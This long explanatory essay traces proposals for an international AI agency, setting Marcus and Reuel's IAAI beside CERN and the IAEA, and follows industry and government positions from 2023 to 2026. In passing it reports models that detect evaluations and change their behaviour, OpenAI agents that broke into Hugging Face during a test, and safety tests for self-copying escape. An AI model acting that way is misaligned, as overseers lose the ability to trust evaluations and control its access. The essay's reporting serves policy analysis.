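CERN began as a proposal by the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949. The following year the American physicist Isidor Rabi got UNESCO to back the idea. Twelve European states signed the CERN Convention in July 1953.

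CERN's convention is mostly about how to pay for and run a laboratory. Members contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN must stay out of military work and publish its results or otherwise make them available. It has no power to inspect another laboratory, set rules for physicists elsewhere or stop an experiment it considers dangerous.

CERN needed no such power, because its members wanted particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. Marcus wanted a similar arrangement for AI in 2017. It suits the technical tasks that he and Reuel proposed for their agency, but not the policy tasks.

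CERN is an imperfect model even for research. In the 1950s no company was building giant accelerators, so CERN could attract physicists by having the best machines. An AI laboratory would compete with companies that already own enormous data centers, and would need their permission to study their best models. Open publication is also easier in particle physics, where new results rarely help criminals. A safety laboratory that found a reliable way around a chatbot's safeguards might have good reason to delay publishing it.

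### How long did each one take?

The table below counts from the first public proposal to the date on which the founding treaty came into force.

| Body | Proposal | Founding treaty | Treaty in force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | September 1944: American invitation to the Chicago conference | December 7, 1944 | April 4, 1947, after a provisional body from 1945 | About 2 years 7 months |
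| IAEA | December 8, 1953: Eisenhower's speech | October 23, 1956 | July 29, 1957, with a first General Conference that October | About 3 years 8 months |
| CERN | December 1949: de Broglie's proposal | July 1, 1953 | September 29, 1954, after a provisional council from 1952 | About 4 years 9 months |
| IAAI | April 18, 2023: Marcus and Reuel's essay | None | None | About 3 years 8 months so far, as of early December 2026 |

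Almost exactly as much time has passed since the essay as passed between Eisenhower's speech proposing his agency and its founding treaty taking effect. The lack of an AI agency does not by itself show unusual slowness. But by this stage states had signed or approved a founding treaty for each of the three older bodies, and nobody has produced one for the IAAI. In July 2026, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers were still calling for an international AI agency while UN meetings on the subject took place in Geneva.

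The comparison is a little unfair to Marcus and Reuel, two academics writing in a magazine. Eisenhower had a nuclear stockpile to offer and a diplomatic service to follow up on his proposal. De Broglie's position was closest to theirs, and CERN took the longest of the three to set up.

The choice of starting dates also makes the older bodies seem quicker to set up than they were. Counting from Baruch's plan, the IAEA took 11 years to create, and it could not inspect most countries' nuclear activities until the 1970s. AI systems have changed a great deal since April 2023, so an AI agency that took that long to acquire its main powers would be preparing for systems no longer in use.

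### Is AI enough like uranium?

Marcus and Reuel presented two models, but readers tended to remember the nuclear one. A Summer 2023 article from CIRSD, a foreign policy think tank, described Marcus and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as pushing for an organization like the IAEA. The criticism that followed mostly targeted OpenAI, which had suggested such a body in May 2023, but much of it also applies to the strict half of Marcus and Reuel's proposal.

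Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, made one of the earliest cases against the idea in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023), he argued that people know how nuclear weapons could destroy the world, but nobody had yet shown a credible way for AI to do so. He concluded that states must agree that a threat is real, and what it consists of, before they will act together against it.

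Stewart was writing about artificial general intelligence, whereas Marcus and Reuel were mainly worried about bias, misinformation and unreliable software. Governments can see how these cause harm, but a biased hiring tool may not frighten them enough to let foreign inspectors into their companies.

Digital Watch's summary *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* gives two further objections, that private companies dominate AI and that AI is intangible. The second objection comes up often. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) also stresses how different the two technologies are, and concludes that nuclear governance would suit AI poorly.

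IAEA safeguards center on accounting for nuclear material, which works less well for AI models because they can be copied. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, take large plants to produce, and give off radiation that instruments can detect. If someone removes some from a storeroom, the next inventory should show the loss. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy it without removing the original, so an inventory will show nothing missing. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries can notice when someone moves nuclear assets, but nobody can contain a model once its developer has released it openly.

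Inspectors can also judge the danger of a quantity of plutonium, because the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb. AI has no similar measure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that many would use tests to decide whether a company may release a model, although researchers do not yet know how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. They quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

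Some models are also harder to inspect than uranium because they behave differently when tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, and that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued more broadly that the nuclear comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Marcus and Reuel would probably agree with part of this, since they expected each industry to need its own guidelines.

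Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, was also pessimistic. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 2026), he called an AI version of the IAEA unlikely, citing the secrecy of advanced projects, the huge number of users, and the speed with which a technology with both civilian and military uses spreads into other systems. He also thought the Pentagon's position would matter.

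Kozyulin called verification "practically impossible" when referring to a comprehensive ban on AI. He is very likely right, because no inspectorate could search every laptop. But an agency could enforce much narrower rules, provided it chose ones that inspectors could check.

### Counting chips instead of models

Defenders of the nuclear analogy usually reply to critics that inspectors should look at the hardware. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialized chips in large data centers. Scholefield and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Outsiders can find a large data center, suppliers can refuse to sell chips to someone, and inspectors can count the chips and estimate how much training they could do. A few companies dominate the supply chain, as with enriched uranium. Brundage is referring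 to this comparison when he says the nuclear analogy is better than many people think.

Most of the proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review would therefore impose extra safety requirements on developers who use more than a certain number of calculations to train a model. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so even people who favor this approach disagree about which models are dangerous.

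The threshold would also have to change over time, because better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with less compute. Under one proposal in the review, governments would meet at least once a year to adjust it, while other researchers suggest adjusting it every couple of months. The IAEA's statute would be a poor model for this, because an amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members through their own constitutional procedures. An AI agency would have to let its board or staff change the threshold.

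Arms control provides some evidence that the checking itself could work. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how rival states told each other the numbers and locations of their weapons, then checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections. To verify test bans, about 300 sensor stations detect the sound waves and particles that explosions produce. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear agreements. The preparation includes developing ways for inspectors to check what chips are doing without learning a company's secrets. Secrecy is less of a concern with uranium, because weighing it does not reveal trade secrets.

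Reuel has since co-written *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report on several possible agreements and how countries could verify compliance with them. According to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed to the report, it deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions do not depend on everything going well. This is sensible because a verification system has to detect cheating.

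Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs. She judged how hard each equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be ready. She took no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Her three worked examples suggest that the easiest tools to copy give the least assurance.

She rated a shared database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA has one that collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts correct the entries by hand. An AI version could track new models, research and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but it would miss anything a company or government kept secret.

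Voluntary reporting ranked in the middle. Governments already give the IAEA information that their agreements don't require, such as trade data. AI companies could likewise publish more about misuse and safety test results, and some already publish a good deal. But the IAEA can check a country's voluntary reports against its compulsory ones and inspectors' findings. An AI agency without compulsory reports would have far less to check companies' voluntary reports against.

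The closest match to nuclear accounting is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, including chips, servers, memory and cooling systems. Krawec gave this a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to demand the list. An agency could make good use of such a list, but someone would have to create the agency first. In the meantime, she recommended an international research program on verification, perhaps within an existing organization such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

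Compute monitoring could therefore make part of the job feasible, chiefly detecting very large training runs, but this may not be the part Marcus and Reuel cared about most. An inspector cannot learn from counting chips whether a chatbot discriminates against women who apply for engineering jobs, or how much online misinformation comes from AI. A training threshold would also miss an amateur who connects existing models into something like AutoGPT, because that involves no training.

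## How did the proposal compare with what AI companies asked for?

On May 16, 2023, four weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, endorsed an international agency for AI before the United States Senate. Marcus was testifying beside him, along with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus recalled in *Controlling AI* (2023) that Altman had told him before the hearing that he supported the idea. Surprised, Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but did not expect him to.

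According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. But he noted that even a great American agency would have no power over AI from other countries, and he asked how an international body could get the authority to regulate everyone fairly.

When Durbin asked about authority, Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade". He wanted the United States to take the lead, but he spent most of the rest of his answer arguing that companies would rather not train 190 different models. That did not address Durbin's question, because a company's wish for uniform rules gives nobody power over a government that rejects them.

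Altman then said he wanted to "echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". He admitted that calling for a global body sounded naive, but pointed to the IAEA as a precedent. He also came closer than Marcus to answering Durbin's question. He said that powerful models need advanced chips, that the number of competitive chips is limited, and that the United States has power over the companies involved. He therefore thought the United States could set international standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with".

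Using control of chips to secure cooperation is more practical than relying on goodwill, but it would not produce the neutral agency that Marcus and Reuel wanted. If one country sets the standards because it controls the chips, others may cooperate without seeing the standards as neutral, and China has the most reason to object.

Altman also became less definite as the hearing went on. When Senator Lindsey Graham said that no world organization would get this right without dealing with China, Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. Altman (2023) was also cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asking policymakers to consider how to apply licensing globally and to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms". He endorsed international rules, but it is less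 clear that he endorsed the agency proposed in the essay.

### Where Altman and Marcus drew the line

Both men told Graham that the government should license powerful AI tools, but they had different tools in mind. Altman said he wanted licensing for later systems, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for what models could do in 2023. His proposed American agency would license any project above a certain level of capability, and could take the license away. Models would have to pass safety tests, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results.

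Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law could define that level. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of compute used in training, with a threshold that would change as methods improved. He preferred to define the level by what a model can do, and gave two offhand examples: manipulating people's behavior or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents.

Altman's first example, a threshold based on persuasion, may have covered more than he intended, because chatbots already on sale might have met it. He had earlier told Senator Josh Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, particularly with an election coming. Marcus cited new research suggesting that language models that express opinions could change their users' opinions.

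Marcus cared more about how many people would use a system. He thought companies could release one to a million or even 10 million people and find the problems early, but should not release it to 100 million without outside review. His rule would require review of a mediocre chatbot with a huge audience, which Altman's might not. It would not cover a very capable model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, which Altman's would. For example, a rule based on the number of users would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July 2026.

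IBM's Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning strict rules for risky uses of AI and none for the technology itself. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said she didn't think so, because existing regulators could handle many of the issues. Under questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she accepted that something more specialized might be necessary later. Her approach resembles Marcus and Reuel's idea of separate guidelines for each industry, but it does not require an international agency.

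### OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that within ten years AI systems might conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" to mean systems dramatically more capable than even AGI.

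They suggested that the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA" for such systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed them, and set the level of security around them. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects it needed to oversee.

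OpenAI's founders proposed building up to an international agency in stages. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the agency's likely requirements, and individual countries would then implement them. This order is sensible, but the plan doesn't explain what would lead governments to then accept an authority with power over all of them.

They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast the most advanced AI improves each year, with the new organization backing the agreement. Marcus and Reuel had not suggested anything as drastic. A limit on the pace of progress would probably have restricted companies more than anything else either side proposed, including inspections.

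The plan was much more lenient toward existing products. Altman and his co-founders thought the risks of current systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without licenses or audits. They also wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other issues, including what an AI "should be allowed to say", to individual countries.

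That last exclusion would remove much of the misinformation work Marcus and Reuel had planned for their agency. There is a good case for it, because a dispute over what counts as false could wreck an agency that also has to stop dangerous training runs. But countries could share tools for detecting machine-written propaganda without agreeing on what their citizens may read.

### Google, Microsoft and four possible institutions

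Google asked for less than OpenAI did. In April 2023, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called only for eventual global guidelines. By June, Microsoft was stressing transparency and safety, and Marcus replied that its current products had neither. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, and outside scientists did not know how that model worked or what OpenAI had trained it on.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, helped write a far more detailed study that July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It examined what an international body might need to do, then divided the work among four bodies. Three of the 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, but most of the others were at universities, so the paper is better read as research than as a statement of either company's policy.

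- A Commission on Frontier AI would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks, roughly as the UN's climate panel does. The authors worried about political interference and the shortage of research to draw on. By comparison, 234 scientists wrote a recent climate assessment, using 14,000 papers.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and help countries adopt them. It might also monitor compliance, like the IAEA or ICAO. The main difficulties would be persuading countries to join and keeping up with the technology.
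- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for people whom the market serves badly. Its models include Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries. The authors warned that in sharing useful systems it might also spread dangerous ones.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need, much as CERN gives physicists accelerators. It might struggle to get that access, and could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models.

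Marcus and Reuel's agency would have done much of the work that Ho and colleagues divided among the commission, the governance organization and the safety project. Combining these roles might be awkward. A scientific panel needs some distance from governments, but a body that sets rules needs governments to take part. A safety laboratory depends on companies for access to their models, and they may be reluctant to help if another department of the same agency might use the findings against them.

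However, four institutions would need four budgets and could easily duplicate each other's work. Ho and colleagues wrote that existing organizations could take on some of the roles, and that other ways of grouping the work might be better.

They also had a more useful answer to Durbin than either witness did. Countries might join the governance organization in return for access to AI technology or computing power. Members could also refuse to import AI from countries that the organization had not certified. An agency could use both methods without any power to punish a government, because they rely on markets and self-interest. However, these methods would work better on countries that need foreign AI than on the United States or China.

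The governance organization would focus on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, because billions of people already use some form of AI and no agency could supervise it all. Ho and colleagues left issues such as bias and privacy for governments and companies to address at home, but they counted misinformation among the problems that AI already causes across borders. Their position therefore lies between the other two, somewhat closer to OpenAI's.

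### Chatbots now or superintelligence later

The table compares the bodies as their authors described them in 2023.

| | Marcus and Reuel's IAAI | OpenAI's authority | Ho and colleagues' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI already in use, such as ChatGPT and AutoGPT, and new developments | Future projects above a threshold of capability or compute | Highly capable, general-purpose AI |
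| Harms addressed | Bias, misinformation, cybercrime and unreliable AI agents | Existential risk | Misuse and accidents with global effects, conflicting rules and unequal access |
| Powers | Research, tools and advice, with inspection left open | Inspections, audits, safety tests, and limits on deployment | Standards and help in meeting them, and possibly monitoring |
| Who sits at the table | Governments, large technology companies, nonprofits, academics and the public | Not specified, beyond "strong public oversight" | Varies, with governments, companies, academics and nonprofits all possible members |
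| Timing | Immediately | Eventually, after voluntary and national steps | No date, with controls on chips and other inputs a longer-term option |

The main disagreement is over which systems to govern. ChatGPT once invented a sexual harassment case, which is the sort of problem Marcus and Reuel wanted their agency to work on. The authority OpenAI proposed would have ignored it. If a company were secretly training a model far beyond GPT-4, that authority's inspectors could demand to see it, whereas the IAAI might only be able to offer advice.

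OpenAI's founders did not want to apply similar standards to much weaker systems because that would "water down" the attention on superintelligence. An inspectorate busy with biased hiring software might well miss a more serious danger.

Marcus sees today's models as a dress rehearsal, which suggests that an agency should start with them rather than wait for a system to cross the threshold. Auditors need practice, and if the agency waits, its staff will be inexperienced when their work matters most. The IAEA's slow development is another reason to start early. One agency could probably oversee both current models and systems above the threshold, with separate departments and budgets, but OpenAI would have had to accept some international scrutiny of the products it was selling.

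### Would the companies write the rules?

Marcus was delighted with the hearing. Soon afterwards, in June, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called for a CERN for AI and something like an IAEA for AI. But Marcus wrote that he was "really, really worried" about regulatory capture. He had the same worry in May, when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and he heard almost no mention of scientists.

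Marcus had described a good future and a bad one in a talk to the International Monetary Fund, and his essay is mainly about what would decide between them. He thought the good future was possible with the right regulation. That would require governments willing to stand up to large companies and to involve scientists, ethicists and civil society. It would also require strong liability laws and binding rules much like those he proposed to the senators. In the bad future, companies write the rules without outsiders.

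At the Senate hearing, Marcus compared regulatory capture to greenwashing. He said that under such capture, government appears to act but nothing really changes, and the paperwork is so heavy that only large firms can cope.

Altman answered that last point by saying that regulators should put pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and leave room for startups, independent researchers and open-source projects. A high licensing threshold does this fairly well, because it would be hard for OpenAI to use licensing against a small competitor that didn't need a license.

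But the same threshold exempted OpenAI's own products, so in 2023 the company could ask for strict international inspections without changing anything it was selling. Anyone sincerely worried about superintelligence might draw the line in the same place, so this does not show bad faith. Still, it suggests that a company can influence regulation as much by choosing what the rules exempt as by making them burdensome.

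Hawley doubted that any agency would stay independent. He said American agencies usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but pointed out that they can take a decade and that existing law has gaps. He might have added that American courts would be of limited help to people abroad or against foreign developers.

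Many people wondered whether Altman was sincere. Marcus, who had often criticized OpenAI and was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious in person in a way that didn't come across on television. A month later, Marcus wrote that Altman was "at least in part sincere" and was not merely trying to keep small competitors out.

Body language is weak evidence, and Marcus did not rely on it much. He argued that Altman's sincerity hardly mattered, because Altman was not the only one making decisions. He mentioned a rumor that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's models and could do what it wanted with them. If Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to race ahead, Altman's worries would not stop him. Altman had told the Senate that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and did not control the company. The two accounts could both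 be true, since Microsoft might have been free to use the models without controlling OpenAI. Either way, Marcus was right that regulation has to work even when executives change their minds or lose their jobs.

### What the companies wanted by 2026

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was asking for binding rules in the United States and much looser arrangements internationally. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

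Its international proposal followed on September 21. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on the United States to lead, and dealt partly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards could cover three things:

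1. How to measure progress towards self-improving AI, including how much research inside a company runs without people.
2. Which automated research should trigger an immediate review by a person.
3. How companies classify and report incidents, using common levels of severity.

OpenAI said these standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether and how to put them into law. The company compared this arrangement to those for aviation and financial stability. It proposed to build on a network of AI safety institutes in ten countries, including Canada and Kenya. China was not among them, even though OpenAI published the plan the same week the White House was due to host Xi Jinping.

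This is partly a retreat from OpenAI's 2023 call for international inspectors, since the international standards it now proposes would not by themselves allow anyone to inspect a laboratory or stop a release. But OpenAI had also said in 2023 that individual countries should act before an international authority took over, and its request to Congress fits that order. Its position is now also closer to the division of labor that Marcus had suggested.

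Altman went a little further at the UN Security Council two days later. He wanted common standards for testing and human oversight so that countries could compare evidence and "verify compliance", Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He said the standards should not lock in the established companies, the same risk of regulatory capture that worried Marcus, and that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

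By 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, were planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), the companies expected to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027 but disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others.

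Such a body could set standards much faster than a treaty organization. It is also close to what Marcus warned against in 2023, when he wrote that nobody would let the drug industry regulate itself entirely. Much would depend on whether a government supervised it and whether outsiders had real votes.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that Altman had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. According to Huxiu's account of that report, he still preferred an international regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the second proposal, the main laboratories would merge. In the third, which Altman opposed, one company would get so far ahead that it could stop its rivals, or "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on), as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one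 company dominating all rivals* (2026) put it.

Huxiu also reported him as saying that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree. This may be the best argument for an outside authority, because a company can sincerely want a limit on the pace of development and still keep speeding up if it fears that it will lose the lead by being cautious. Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027, on the grounds that automated research might let capabilities advance faster than efforts to govern them.

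OpenAI made a similar point about competition on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that laboratories would agree on a series of thresholds and show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not lose out, and said pausing its own most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

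Three and a half years earlier, the same two men had proposed an authority that could inspect laboratories and restrict what they deployed. Their new plan did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

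## What was the Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI, and what became of it?

The Center for the Advancement of Trustworthy AI (CATAI) was an attempt to start some of the proposed agency's work with philanthropic money instead of waiting for governments. Marcus announced it in July 2023, less than three months after the Economist essay. Its main idea was "governance-in-a-box", a package of tools and advice for countries that lacked the expertise to regulate AI. There is little public record of the center after its launch.

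### From governments to philanthropists

In early May 2023, Marcus wrote that he had spent all his time since his TED talk gathering collaborators and speaking to leaders in government, business and science. He ended by asking philanthropists for help.

Over the next two months, Marcus worked on a plan with Reuel and Karen Bakker, a geographer at the University of British Columbia who was affiliated with Harvard. He announced the center in his keynote at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, a UN event where he had also spoken in 2017. Its first philanthropic partner was Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife, Pam.

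The next day, in *Jumpstarting AI Governance*, Marcus explained why he had turned to philanthropy. Some world leaders now favored international regulation, but he noted that negotiating it could take many years. He also feared that the large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The governments' "photo ops" had not convinced him that scientists and civil society would have enough influence. He wondered whether philanthropists could start something faster and more independent than what governments and technology companies would produce together.

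Marcus still hoped for a joint effort in which governments played an important part, and he wanted the center to help bring it about. But he did not say that the center would grow into the IAAI. CATAI was a small private group, not a global body, and it offered help to any government that wanted it.

Of the three, only Marcus is clearly a founder. The World Economic Forum's *Gary Marcus*, a short biography, calls him the center's "CEO and Founder". In his launch post, Marcus describes Reuel and Bakker as "collaborators", though he also writes "we are launching" the center and says that all three had developed the plan. Reuel and Bakker seem to have helped create the center, but the post does not give either of them a formal title.

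### What was in the box?

Marcus described the package as "turnkey tools, training, consulting, and best practices for AI regulation". The tools would help a government audit AI systems, including new ones before release, for problems such as bias, unreliability and misinformation. The training and consulting would presumably help officials use the tools and write rules to go with them.

If a country's labor ministry worried that employers were using chatbots to sort job applications, CATAI might give it a ready-made test for bias, train staff to run the test, and supply a model rule on what an employer must do if a chatbot fails. Marcus thought everyone already knew the general principles of transparency, privacy and accountability, and he wanted to help countries "put teeth into those expectations".

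The package was for countries without the expertise to develop their own AI rules, and CATAI would adapt it to each country's needs. Ideally, these countries would get it at minimal cost, with philanthropists covering part of the expense. Marcus did not say who would pay the rest, how much Omidyar Network was giving, or which countries might receive it first.

This plan avoided the question of authority that Marcus could not answer at the Senate hearing. CATAI needed no authority, because each government could adopt and enforce the package under its own law. A country could start without waiting for other countries to sign anything.

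But countries short of AI experts may also be short of inspectors and lawyers. A free audit tool does not help much if nobody has time to run it, or if the ministry cannot afford to fight a large company in court. Training would help with the first problem, but the second needs funding every year.

The tools also needed a lot of work. One reader commented under Marcus's post that researchers were only starting to publish papers on the technical basis for auditing and had a long way to go. Marcus wrote that countries might adopt the package quickly *if* the center could produce the right one. He planned to work with agencies already drafting related standards, which would have saved some effort.

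### Would the companies have listened?

Marcus thought there was "safety in numbers" because the large technology companies would have to take procedures seriously if many countries adopted the same ones. He thought common standards would benefit companies too, partly by making it easier for their systems to work together.

For example, suppose an AI company earns $2 million a year in each of 40 small countries, and complying with one country's rules costs it $30 million a year. If only one country has rules, the company will leave that country. But if all 40 have identical rules, the company can do the work once and keep $80 million a year in revenue, so it has good reason to comply.

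Getting to 40 countries is hard because, with these numbers, the company gains nothing from complying until a sixteenth country joins. Before then, any country that enforces the rules may lose the product, so each would rather let others go first.

Customization could also weaken the countries' bargaining position. If each national version added $1.5 million to the company's costs, complying in all 40 countries would cost $90 million, and the company would do better to leave them all. CATAI could safely have translated the package or changed which ministry ran it, but the tests and the evidence companies had to supply would need to stay much the same everywhere.

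A government must also be willing to block a product that its citizens like. Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later after making changes. One country can therefore get results, but Italy is a large, rich market with an experienced privacy regulator and European Union law behind it. Most of the countries Marcus wanted to help would have had none of these advantages.

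A few big markets would therefore matter more than many small ones. India alone could give the group more weight than dozens of small states. But big countries are more likely to have their own experts and to want their own rules, which is a problem for the plan.

The package would still have been of some use without this leverage. A regulator can test a chatbot already on the market by sending it questions, as any customer can, and doesn't need the company's help to publish the results or stop ministries from buying the product. Reviewing a model before release is much harder, because the company has to hand over something the public can't use yet. If a small country insists on a review, the company can launch elsewhere first. So the auditing tools were probably the most promising part of the package, and the prerelease reviews the least promising.

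No evidence has emerged that anyone tried the plan on a large enough scale to find out.

### What can be traced after the launch?

Bakker died in August 2023, about a month after the announcement. Losing one of the three people who had developed the plan was presumably a serious setback, but there seems to be no published account of how it affected the center.

Marcus had described the response in Geneva as "amazing" and expected to announce more partners soon. Web searches turn up no second partner, staff list, grants, publications or country that received governance-in-a-box, and no announcement that the center had closed. A small group can advise governments without advertising it, so tax filings would be better evidence, if CATAI ever registered as a separate organization.

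Omidyar Network, the center's first partner, announced a further investment in generative AI soon after the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Omidyar Network wanted more people to have a say in how companies develop AI and how governments oversee it, so that "a few dominant players" would not decide its future. Marcus had similar aims for CATAI, but that does not show that the center received any of the money.

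The World Economic Forum still listed Marcus as CATAI's chief executive in 2026. This is weak evidence that the center was active, because biographies often go years without an update. The same page lists him as chief executive of Geometric Intelligence, although it mentions that company's sale to Uber.

Marcus does not appear to have talked about the center much. His October 2023 essay on international AI governance mentions his TED talk, the Economist article and his Senate testimony, but not CATAI, which was then three months old. When he introduced himself at a meeting connected with a papal audience in October 2026, he talked about his research and the company he sold to Uber but did not mention the center, according to the transcript he published in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026). The center may have been a minor part of his work by then.

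### Does Marcus still want an international agency?

He still supports international institutions for AI, but the IAAI has not featured in his recent public proposals, which mostly concern the United States.

Marcus last clearly repeated the 2023 proposal in that October essay. A group including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had just called for safety reviews before release, audits, licensing, international governance and more money for safety research. Marcus wrote that these recommendations mirrored the Economist proposal in many ways, and he again quoted the description of the IAAI. He also counted himself among those who "continue to favor a CERN for AI safety".

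The essay makes a better case for the laboratory than for the agency. One of the unsolved problems Marcus described was that AI could not reliably foresee the harm its recommendations might cause. An inspector could confirm that a company had this problem, but researchers would have to solve it. Marcus thought the cleverest attempt at safety so far was Anthropic's "constitutional AI", which uses a set of written principles to train a model, but he found it inadequate and saw few alternatives.

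In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, Marcus argued that the best single thing Congress could do was create a lasting, powerful and nimble American agency for AI. He explained in an interview, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), that senators could not write a new law for every new model. He did not expect Congress to act soon, and thought some other countries would do so first. He also wanted the American government to fund research into forms of AI that might be safer and easier to control. This is much like his CERN idea, but with a single government paying.

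The interview did not cover a global body. But Marcus said the book made about 11 policy proposals, and the interview covered only some of them, so the omission does not show that he had dropped the idea.

In September 2025 Marcus signed an appeal to governments to agree on "red lines" for AI, meaning things it should never be allowed to do or be used to do. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa presented it to the UN General Assembly. The appeal had about 200 signatories and asked for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and had a different view of what current models were doing, but signed because "we have let too much slide".

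An agreement on red lines would be narrower than the IAAI, leaving out most of the everyday problems that Marcus and Reuel wanted to study, such as biased hiring. It would also be stricter, because it would forbid some things outright, which their essay never proposed. Enforcing it would probably require an international inspectorate, or at least national inspectorates that trusted each other's findings.

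Marcus had plenty of chances to bring the agency up again in 2026. On August 31, he discussed the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They were a far more powerful version of the problem he and Reuel had seen in AutoGPT. In PBS News Hour's *AI agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (2026), he read out a message in which an agent noted that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". He said OpenAI should have had a system watching for that kind of statement.

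He proposed industry standards that would change with the technology, like those in finance. Companies would have to monitor their agents and keep them in secure test environments, and would face criminal liability if they failed to and caused harm. He did not mention an international body, but the interview lasted six and a half minutes and was about one American company's mistakes, so the omission may not mean much.

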